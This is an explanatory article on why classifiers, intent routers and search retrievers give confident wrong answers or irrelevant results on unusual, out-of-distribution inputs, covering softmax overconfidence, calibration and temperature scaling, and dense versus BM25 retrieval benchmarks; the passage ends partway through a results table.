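# How narrow AI systems fail on unusual inputs: confident errors and irrelevant results outside the training distribution

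## What makes an input unusual, and why narrow systems meet so many

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A standard method for flagging unfamiliar images picked out the dogs barely better than chance. The classifier had only three labels and could not output "none of these".

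A narrow AI system is one that its builders made for a fixed task and score on inputs like those in its training data. Web search engines, film recommenders and spam filters all fit, and so does a program that sorts customer questions by department. On their usual inputs they tend to work well. They also produce an output for more or less anything: a classifier has a highest-scoring label for every input, and a ranking formula has a top document for every string of characters, gibberish included. Trouble starts with the *unusual query*, meaning a query unlike those that the builders trained or tuned the system on, because it is rare, oddly worded, ambiguous or meaningless. (People also design inputs to fool such systems on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

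### The assumption of a single source

Most machine learning rests on an assumption about where the data come from. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a right answer $y$. Training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average error on the $n$ examples, a quantity called the empirical risk:

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The builder cares about the true risk, which is the expected error on the inputs that turn up in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that the empirical risk approaches the true risk as examples accumulate, provided that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the later inputs. Statisticians call these conditions the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed".

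Even when the assumption holds, it guarantees only good average performance. A search engine that fails on every query in some one-percent slice of its traffic loses just one percentage point of accuracy, and its builders may never notice. Often the assumption doesn't hold. Sometimes conditions change after training. A model that predicts electricity demand from past usage and weather goes wrong as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Sometimes the builders cause the mismatch themselves by cleaning up their data. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, someone collecting handwriting samples throws out the illegible characters, though writers will go on producing them.

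### Two kinds of shift, and plain rarity

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training examples, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it doesn't.

A travel site might train a classifier on short typed queries, such as "cheap flights to Osaka", to send each query to the flights, hotels or car hire department. If the site then adds voice search, a customer might say "um, what's the least I could pay to get myself over to Osaka by air". The wording is unlike the training queries, but the right answer is still flights. This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, differs between training and use, but the distribution of right answers for a given input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same.

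Another customer asks "can I appeal a refused visa". No department handles visas, so all three labels are wrong. This is *semantic shift*, where the right answer is not among the system's possible outputs. Tamang and colleagues formally define it as a change in $P(Y|X)$. That definition would also cover an old query whose right answer has changed, but their examples are of new categories, such as a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. Li and colleagues define it only by unseen classes.

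The distinction matters because the two shifts call for opposite behaviour. The classifier should still output "flights" for the rambling flight request, but for the visa question it should output nothing or pass the customer to a person. A system that rejects every unfamiliar input will turn away the first customer, and one that never rejects any will misdirect the second.

An input can be rare and still belong to the training distribution. "Flights to Longyearbyen" may appear once in a million queries on the travel site, but it comes from the same customers using the same search box as the training queries did. Li and colleagues make the same point about outliers in general, which can lie in sparse regions of the training distribution even when no shift has occurred. The system may still get a rare query wrong because it had so few examples to learn from. When a query is missing from the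 training sample, it is often hard to tell from the text alone whether it is rare or outside the distribution, because nobody has the full distribution, only a sample of it.

### The long tail

Search engines constantly receive unusual queries because, although a few queries are very common, a vast number occur only once or twice. Slides from the U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google divide queries by frequency into a head, a torso and a tail, with "United Airlines" as an example from the head. The many queries that are each rare but together make up much of the traffic are called the *long tail*. Users and items have long tails too. For example, most films in a large catalogue have few viewers.

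Fifteen percent of each day's Google searches are ones the company has not seen before, according to Google's *Our approach to Search*. Search Engine Roundtable (2022) reports that the share fell from 25% in 2007 to 15% in 2013 and has stayed there. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller had thought that AI systems might raise the share, but he told a conference that the company keeps recalculating it and getting about 15%. Google handles over five trillion searches a year, according to its marketing site, Think with Google, so 15% is roughly two billion new searches a day.

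This figure shows that no log of past queries, however long, contains everything people will type tomorrow, but it is not a count of two billion OOD inputs. Many of those searches must be new combinations of ordinary words, such as a familiar route with a new date, which a decent system will handle easily. Google's statement also doesn't define when two searches count as the same, so changing a single word might be enough to make a search "new". Conversely, a query that thousands of people have typed can still be ambiguous or have no good page to answer it.

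The form of queries is changing as well. In AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, queries are three times as long as traditional ones, and nearly one in six is made by voice or image, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. PPC Land (2026) reports that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026. Some of this novelty never reaches ordinary search, because Google first splits a complex prompt into several simpler queries, according to Search Engine Journal. The retrieval system then works on familiar-looking text, though the splitting can lose part of the meaning.

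### What happens to a query

A search engine handles a query in stages, and each stage works with whatever the previous one passed on.

The first is interpretation. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes language models that correct spelling, add synonyms and estimate what the person wants, so that "change laptop brightness" finds a manufacturer's page about how to "adjust laptop brightness". Google says the synonym system improves over 30% of searches. But these models may misread unusual wording, since a rare word one letter away from a common one looks a lot like a typing error.

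Retrieval comes next and cuts billions of pages down to a set of candidates. *Lexical retrieval* finds documents that share words with the query and gives rare words more weight, usually with the BM25 formula. *Dense retrieval* uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, users or items so that similar things lie close together. It returns the documents whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Google's RankEmbed model places queries and documents in one such space. PPC Land, drawing on testimony from the antitrust trial, reports that RankEmbed uses 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters, and that it particularly helps with long-tail queries, where the right page may not contain the searcher's words.

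Ranking then puts the candidates in order. Google lists relevance, source quality, page usability and the searcher's context among its signals. Because of context, a search for "football" brings up different teams in Chicago and London. Google also uses aggregated records of how people interacted with earlier results. A query that nobody has typed before has no such record of its own, so the system must rely on its general model of what relevant pages look like.

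Increasingly there is a fourth stage, in which a large language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word) writes an answer. Google shows this answer above its results and calls it an *AI Overview*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described the general method in its remedies ruling in the Google case. The product turns the user's prompt into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and adds the retrieved text to the model's input, which the model uses to write a response. Engineers call this *grounding*. The court found that language models on their own answer reasonably well about things that appear often in their training data but struggle with lesser-known information, which is a good reason to ground them. But it also heard testimony that these products treat search results as fact. Poor search results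 for a rare query therefore end up in the answer, which is one cause of the errors people have found in AI Overviews. To ground its Gemini models quickly, Google uses a system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than full Search and returns lower-quality results.

A recommender's input is the user's history of what they watched, bought, rated or skipped, rather than a typed query. A typical design compresses that history into an embedding, finds items with nearby embeddings, and ranks them by the predicted chance of a click or a purchase. An unusual input is therefore a user with almost no history or with tastes that few others share. Search engines can also use history along with the query, as Google does when it uses past searches to rank results.

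### Scores, and how researchers measure them

For each possible label a classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the travel site's classifier gives the visa question logits of 4 for flights, 1 for hotels and 0 for car hire. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. The formula divides all of the probability among the three departments and leaves none for "something else".

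A model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own output. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the share of outputs that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Builders can check calibration only on data with known answers, and they usually use in-distribution data. Under semantic shift, every label the model can give is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

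The standard measure for search results is *nDCG@10*, which scores the quality of the first ten results. It adds up their relevance, giving less weight to results lower in the ranking, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible ordering. Scores here run from 0 to 100, though many papers use a scale of 0 to 1.

AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well a detector separates OOD inputs from normal ones. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5; the detector that Li and colleagues tried on the dogs got 0.537. *FPR@95* is closer to what an operator would experience. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. A detector with a good AUROC can still let through many OOD inputs at that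 threshold.

### Brittleness before and after learning

Complaints about this kind of failure go back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied hundreds of if-then rules taken from specialists. In 1983 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend past the scope their designers had in mind and "they usually do not recognize their own limitations". In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) traced this brittleness to a lack of common sense. Their example is a medical rule that if the doctor asked the patient "Do you have x?" and the answer was yes, the program should conclude that the patient has x. The rule looks sound to human readers because they already know about doctors, patients and interviews. The program lacks this knowledge, which *CYC* illustrates by rewriting the rule in arbitrary symbols, so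 that it begins "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D". The rule doesn't allow for a patient who misheard the question, misremembered or lied. It also doesn't require B to be a patient, so it would run on a case from outside medicine too.

Lenat's group argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their expertise runs out, and that a program could do the same if somebody wrote that knowledge down. Their Cyc project set out to write it down by hand. Given general facts about communicating and remembering, Cyc would infer six ways in which the medical rule could fail. A later column in Cognitive World put the number of items in Cyc at 15 million, including the fact that whoever owns a thing owns all its parts.

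Search engines and classifiers mostly learned from examples instead. This removed much of the old brittleness, because a learned model can handle misspellings and paraphrases that no rule-writer would have thought to list. But it also made the system's limits harder to see. Anyone could find out what an expert system covered by reading its rules, whereas a learned model covers whatever region of inputs its training data happened to fill, and no one records what that region is. The question-asking function in Lenat's medical example could at least return "unknown", but an ordinary classifier computes a full set of probabilities for any input in the right format.

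Errors also became harder to repair. Someone maintaining an expert system could trace a wrong diagnosis to one rule and add an "unless" clause. A neural network's mistake is spread over many numerical weights, and it may come from a regularity that no one intended the model to learn. Tamang and colleagues note that models trained to minimise average error often pick up such incidental features. In their example, the training photographs show dogs on grass, and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A person can still easily recognise the dog, but a model that learned to rely on the grass has lost its main clue.

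## Why a classifier can be most confident where it knows least

The travel site's classifier sent the visa question to the flights department with 94% confidence, though its training examples included no visa questions. That high confidence comes partly from softmax and partly from how a trained network extends the patterns it learned to inputs unlike its training examples.

### No room for "none of these"

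Softmax uses only the differences between logits. If every logit drops by 10, each $e^{z_k}$ shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when the formula divides by the total. The visa question's logits of 4, 1 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as −6, −9 and −10. Three very low logits might have been a useful sign that the query has little to do with any department, but softmax discards that information and still gives the department with the highest logit a probability of 94%.

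With $K$ labels, confidence can't fall below $1/K$, its value when all the logits are equal. The travel classifier's closest output to "none of these" is an even three-way split, which a customer who wants a flight, a hotel and a car could also produce. Ordinary training doesn't push unfamiliar queries towards an even split anyway. Every training example has a right label, and the usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the penalty by raising confidence. Training therefore rewards high confidence where there are examples and sets no target for inputs elsewhere.

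### Confidence that grows with distance

Take a classifier with one number $x$ as its input and two classes, A and B. Suppose that the training inputs lay between −2 and 2, and that training produced a logit of 0 for A and $2x$ for B. The confidence in B is then

$$p_B = \frac{e^{2x}}{1 + e^{2x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

At $x = 1$ this comes to 0.88, and at the edge of the training data, $x = 2$, it is 0.98. At $x = 5$ it is 0.99995. The classifier had no examples anywhere near 5, so its near-certainty there rests entirely on a straight line that nobody checked beyond 2. (At $x = -5$ it is just as confident in A.)

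In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of neural networks behaves as the title describes in any number of dimensions. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and many networks consist of layers of ReLUs joined by weighted sums.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. Among inputs that produce the same on-off pattern, the network does nothing except multiply by fixed weights and add constants, so every logit is a linear function of the input. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, all of them convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
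2. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. That line can't leave a convex region and later come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed weights for the region. One class has the steepest slope, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

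4. As the lead grows, softmax drives that class's probability towards 1.

The proof holds only if the classes have different slopes in the region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. They also tried the construction on real classifiers, multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

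The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit, but a pixel has a maximum brightness. When the researchers forced the scaled-up noise back into the permitted range, the ordinary classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

The architecture matters more. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, which score an input by how close it is to the training examples, approach an even split between the classes far from the data. Many newer networks also include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, so making an input a hundred times larger changes little. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, one such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from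 the training data. In its experiments with small networks, the output soon levelled off with the step, but without it continued whatever trend it had at the edge of the training data. But these networks predicted quantities, and a bound on a classifier's logits doesn't guarantee low confidence, because a gap of only 10 between two logits already gives one class a probability of 0.99995.

The argument applies less directly to text, because a query can't be scaled up like a numeric input. Repeating a word has a similar effect in a simple classifier that counts words. If each "flight" adds 2 to the flights logit, five mentions in a long complaint about a refused visa add 10, and the classifier may label the complaint "flights" with over 99.9% confidence. Modern text classifiers mostly use layer normalisation and don't add up word counts, so distance from the training data is probably a smaller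 cause of their confident errors than the features they learn.

### Features that only separate the known classes

Li and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane. This can happen if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. For example, a classifier that identifies cats by their pointed ears might label an aeroplane a cat because its tail fin is also a pointed shape near the top of the picture. A person would rule out both animals because the aeroplane has no fur, but training doesn't reward the classifier for detecting fur, since it doesn't help tell cats from dogs.

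A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label right, like the grass in the dog photographs. Shortcuts make the problem worse, because a horse on grass has the main feature the classifier uses to recognise dogs. But the problem can also occur without shortcuts. Pointed ears are a sensible way to distinguish cats from dogs, and a classifier that relies on them can still go wrong on aeroplanes, even if it has learned nothing false about cats or dogs.

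An experiment by Hein and colleagues helps separate this cause from distance. They trained a network on handwritten digits until it misread only 0.51% of new ones, then recorded its average confidence on other kinds of image. They also trained a second network on both digits and noise images, penalizing it for confidence on the noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. Since there are ten digits, the lowest possible confidence is 0.10.

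| Images shown | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Clothing | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Grey photographs of objects | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Random noise | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The ordinary network was most confident about letters, the images most like digits. Letters consist of the same pen strokes that a digit classifier relies on. Training with noise eliminated the excess confidence on noise and photographs but barely reduced it on letters.

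The CIFAR-10 classifier gave a similar result. After ordinary training, its average confidence was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Noise training cut this to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other things, confidence stayed at 0.76. Before noise training, the classifier was also 0.83 confident on pure noise, so resemblance to the training images isn't the only thing that raises confidence. The researchers didn't trace which features produced these outputs, so the role of shared strokes is an inference. But it is hard to explain why noise training, a remedy for empty regions of the input space, would fail on letters unless the letters contain features that the digit classifier uses.

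### Calibration on familiar data

A classifier can be badly wrong about aeroplanes and still have trustworthy confidence on cats and dogs. Researchers usually check this with the *expected calibration error*. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

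$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. An error of 10 percentage points means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points on average.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the accurate deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated even on familiar data. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a much less accurate five-layer network of a 1998 design. During part of the deep network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for the same images got worse.

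Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The builder chooses the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on held-out examples with known answers. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. With $T = 2$, the visa question's probabilities change from 94%, 5% and 2% to 74%, 16% and 10%. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. For the 110-layer network, this single adjustment cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. *Temperature scaling* remains a standard choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a model after training.

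### What happens when the data shift

Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when that assumption fails in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. In the worst quarter of these conditions, an unadjusted network had a calibration error of at least 28.8 points. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, lowered that threshold to 18.0 points, which is still far more than the error on undistorted images.

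Temperature scaling helped even less on other data. The researchers randomly replaced some of the input categories for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, roughly as happens when old products disappear and new ones arrive. Temperature scaling raised the model's median calibration error from 9.7 points to 11.3. They also trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and gave it posts from ten others, and temperature scaling did little to reduce its confidence on those posts.

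A single temperature corrects the average overconfidence on familiar data. When blurring lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence, overconfidence grows and the old correction is too small. Inputs from unknown classes are harder to correct for. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, and dividing every gap by the same $T$ doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence. If the aeroplane has a wider gap than most cats do, the classifier will be more confident about the aeroplane than about most cats at any temperature.

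In the one-dimensional example, setting $T = 2$ changes the logit from $2x$ to $x$. Confidence at $x = 5$ drops from 0.99995 to 0.993, but it is back to 0.99995 at $x = 10$ because the temperature only stretches the scale. Raising the temperature without limit would bring the classifier's confidence on the aeroplane down toward 0.5, even though its chance of being right is zero, and would make its confidence scores useless on cats and dogs.

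### Newer models

Some newer image classifiers no longer show the overconfidence found in 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older and three newer classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was too low, which gave it a calibration error of 9.4 points.

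Distorting the images still raises confidence relative to accuracy, but a model that starts out underconfident can undergo some of this rise before it becomes overconfident. On a new set of photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, partly because the rise in confidence relative to accuracy offset their initial underconfidence. The older models' error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

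Temperature scaling can also do harm when a model is underconfident. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on every input. On familiar images, this cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6. But it also raises confidence on unfamiliar images, where the model's lower confidence had helped protect against overconfidence. On the most severely distorted images, the adjusted version of EVA, another of the newer models, was 3.4 points worse calibrated than the unadjusted version.

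The advantage may not extend to specialised work. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the models on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the test images. Calibration error again rose along with mistakes, in both newer and older designs. The researchers suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs. A company's private query log is probably more like the skin lesion photographs, since little public data closely resembles it.

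Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more hopeful results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, which covers 420 models and eight tasks. The shifts were real, such as a hospital changing scanners or wildlife cameras recording in new places. Classifiers built on *foundation models*, which are large models already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both under shift and on familiar images.

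The researchers also found a simple way to improve temperature scaling. When fitting the temperature, they added some photographs of surface textures unrelated to the task, about one for every ten familiar images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. On several tasks it made calibration worse on familiar data, as one would expect if a single temperature has to suit both familiar and shifted data. The benefit disappeared when the researchers averaged several models together, and in that case they advise fitting each temperature on familiar data alone.

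Both studies used only images, and their calibration tests used shifted images whose correct label was still one of the available classes. The results are therefore better evidence about the rambling request for a flight to Osaka than about the visa question.

### Routing every query to a fixed list

An *intent classifier* is the part of a digital assistant that assigns each request to one of a fixed list of actions, such as checking a bank balance or sending a text. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced CLINC150, a test with 150 intents, many more than the travel site's classifier has. They paid people to write requests for each intent, as well as 1,200 requests that fit none of them. BERT, a language model they trained further for this task, chose the right intent for about 96% of the requests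 that fit one.

Requests outside the 150 intents are often similar to requests within them. One intent covers sending texts, such as "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way", but "create a contact labeled mom" belongs to no intent. If "mom" appears mainly in requests to send texts, a classifier can rely heavily on that word and still do well on all 150 intents. It would never have to learn the difference between texting a person and saving their number, just as the cat-dog classifier never had to learn to detect fur. When a user tries to create a contact, the assistant may then ask what the message should say.

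Adding a 151st class for everything else solves only part of the problem. When Larson and colleagues trained BERT with 100 examples of out-of-scope requests in this class, it caught only 40% of new ones. With 250 examples it caught 59%, compared with 52% when they instead rejected requests on which BERT had low confidence. The best system of any kind caught 66%, but it was less accurate than BERT on ordinary requests. The extra class lets the model output "none of these", but its examples have little in common except that they don't belong in the other classes. Li and colleagues found the same limit with images, where an "other" class trained on cups and skyscrapers caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters.

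More recent systems do considerably better on this test. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier received written descriptions of its categories, including one called "Out of scope" for text that fit none of the others. It put 891 of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test requests there, along with 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. Some of the errors came from reading too literally, such as taking "sorry i missed that" as an apology when the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself. Others were faults in the test, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope although weather is one of the test's intents. The gain probably comes partly from the written descriptions, which can specify what a category excludes, unlike bare labels, and partly from the classifier's general knowledge of language.

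Running a large language model on every request takes time and money, so some builders use one only as a second opinion. The system in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) sends each request to a small classifier first. If the classifier's uncertainty is above a threshold, a language model chooses among the top few intents or marks the request as out of scope. This works when the classifier is uncertain, but if it confidently classifies "create a contact labeled mom" as a request to send a text, the language model never receives the request.

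## How retrieval returns irrelevant documents for unfamiliar wording

A search engine compares the query with the documents themselves instead of a fixed list of labels, so it can handle requests that fit none of an intent classifier's categories. But dense retrieval has a similar problem to the classifier's, because some document's embedding is always the nearest to the query's, even when it is far away.

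### Training, encoding and ranking

Dense retrieval relies on *encoders*, neural networks that turn a text into an embedding. Many systems have one encoder for queries and another for documents. DPR, an influential design from 2020, starts both from BERT, the language model that Larson and colleagues used as an intent classifier.

The builder collects pairs of a query and a document that answers it, then trains the encoders on one batch of pairs at a time. In a batch of 64, each query has one right document, and the 63 documents belonging to the other queries serve as wrong ones. A common penalty for a query $q$ is

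$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(q,\,d_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, $d^+$ is the right document, the sum runs over all 64 documents, and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is softmax again, with documents in place of labels. Training lowers the penalty by moving each query's embedding towards that of its own document and away from the others, so the method is called *contrastive training*.

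Most of the other 63 documents are about something else, so the model learns only coarse differences of topic from them. Builders therefore add *hard negatives*, which are documents that share many words with the query but don't answer it. In *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) point out that a model learns only the distinctions its training requires. This is also why the cat-dog classifier never learned to detect fur.

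After training, the document encoder processes the whole collection once and stores the embeddings. For each query, the system computes an embedding, compares it with the stored ones (usually by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings), and returns the $k$ most similar documents. Large systems use an index that finds the nearest embeddings approximately, without checking them all.

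### Why something always comes back

*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) defines a retriever as a system that receives a query and a number $k$ and must return an ordered list of $k$ documents. The definition does not allow a shorter list.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, so each is a direction on a circle. Document A points to 10 degrees and document B to 80 degrees. A query at 20 degrees has a cosine of 0.98 with A and 0.5 with B, so A ranks first, as it should. A query at 200 degrees points away from both documents, with cosines of −0.98 and −0.5, so B ranks first. The searcher sees a top result in both cases, and its rank doesn't show that the second query had no good match.

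A builder who wants to hide results below some minimum similarity has to fit that cutoff to each model separately, using some queries that have no good match. This is because contrastive training only compares documents with one another. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves the training loss unchanged, as it does with a classifier's logits. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a small retriever with and without an extra penalty that pushes documents apart. On a collection of financial texts, the average cosine between two random documents was 0.80 without the penalty and 0.14 with it, yet both versions ranked search results equally well, scoring 35.5 in nDCG@10. A cosine of 0.5 between two documents would therefore be low in the first version and high in the second.

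BM25, the standard formula for lexical retrieval, does have a natural zero. It scores a document $d$ by adding up a contribution from each word $t$ of the query:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

$\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, and $f(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the document. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for the document's length relative to the average. The builder sets $k_1$ and $b$. A word that doesn't occur in the document adds nothing, so if the query is random letters, every document scores zero and the engine can show an empty page.

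One shared word is enough to prevent that. Suppose the travel site's help pages don't mention visas, and a customer searches for "can I appeal a refused visa". BM25 may well return a page about appealing a refused refund, because it contains two of the query's less common words. Dense retrieval would probably return the same page, because it is about a similar dispute. BM25 is better known for the opposite weakness, missing good documents. A search for "spectacles" won't find a page that says only "glasses", whereas a dense retriever can learn to place the two words close together.

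### Old defeats on new subjects

For several years, dense retrieval had a reputation for working only on the kind of text it was trained on. Much of the evidence came from *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 18 datasets covering nine kinds of task, from fact checking to finding biomedical papers. The paper tested ten retrieval systems, most of them trained on MS MARCO, a collection of over 500,000 web searches paired with passages that answer them.

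On MS MARCO itself, a dense model called TAS-B scored 40.8 in nDCG@10, compared with 22.8 for BM25. But TAS-B scored lower than BM25 on ten of the 18 BEIR datasets and was 2.8% worse on average. Another dense model, ANCE, was 7.4% worse than BM25 on average, and DPR, which was trained on question-answering datasets rather than MS MARCO, was 47.7% worse.

Some of the largest losses to BM25 came on tasks least like the training data. On Touché-2020, where the task is to find arguments on a debatable question, TAS-B scored 16.2 and BM25 scored 36.7. The documents TAS-B returned had a median length of 14 words, which is too short for much of an argument. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, the penalty that TAS-B's training minimised, which favoured short texts.

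Part of the gap between the dense models and BM25 came from how the test makers labelled the data. Nobody can judge every pair of query and document, so people usually judge only the documents that existing systems find and count the rest as irrelevant. Those systems mostly matched words. For one dataset, a collection of papers about COVID-19, Thakur and colleagues judged 980 missing pairs by hand. ANCE's score rose from 65.4 to 73.5, passing BM25's, which rose only from 65.6 to 66.8. But even with the new labels, TAS-B reached just 55.5 and DPR 44.5, so biased labels can't account for all of the dense models' losses.

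### Simple questions about obscure people

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, used plainer questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They used fixed templates to turn 24 kinds of facts from the database Wikidata into questions. A system passed if one of the first 20 passages it retrieved contained the answer.

DPR succeeded on 80.1% of questions from Natural Questions, the collection it was trained on, compared with 64.4% for BM25. On the new questions, DPR succeeded 49.7% of the time and BM25 72.0%. For questions about birthplaces, the rates were 25.4% for DPR and 75.3% for BM25.

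These questions are unusual only because of the names in them. When the researchers sorted people and things by how many Wikipedia links point to them, DPR did well on the most linked but quickly got worse as the number of links fell, while BM25 was less sensitive to that number. A rare name is an ideal search term for BM25 because hardly any other document contains it, whereas DPR's encoders have to turn a name they have rarely or never processed into a useful vector.

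Dense retrievers can learn to handle unfamiliar names with the right training. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions whose names shared no words with the test names, and its retrieval accuracy rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Training on a different wording from the test questions, "What is the birthplace of [E]?", worked just as well, so the model hadn't just memorised a phrase. Updating only the passage encoder raised accuracy to 72.8%, while updating only the question encoder raised it to 45.4%. Before this training, the passages that answer birthplace questions had similar embeddings, and when passages are that close together, changing the question's embedding can't reliably single out the right one.

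The birthplace training repaired that failure but lowered DPR's pass rate on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that later off-the-shelf retrievers also have blind spots for particular entities, and shows that small models called probes can predict which entities a retriever will miss.

### Larger retrievers and five kinds of rewording

Newer retrievers are built on large language models, and many are trained to take a short description of the task along with the query. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues compared three of these instruction-trained models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) with BM25, two smaller dense models and three models specialised for reasoning. They used 30 datasets from four benchmarks: MS MARCO, BEIR, BRIGHT and BrowseComp-Plus. Matching BRIGHT's queries with an answer takes some reasoning, and BrowseComp-Plus has intricate questions and very long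 web documents.

| Average nDCG@10 | BM25 | Contriever (small) | Qwen3 | GTE | ReasonEmbed (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 40.2 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| BEIR | 42.0 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 48.3 |
| BRIGHT | 14.5 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 37.9 |
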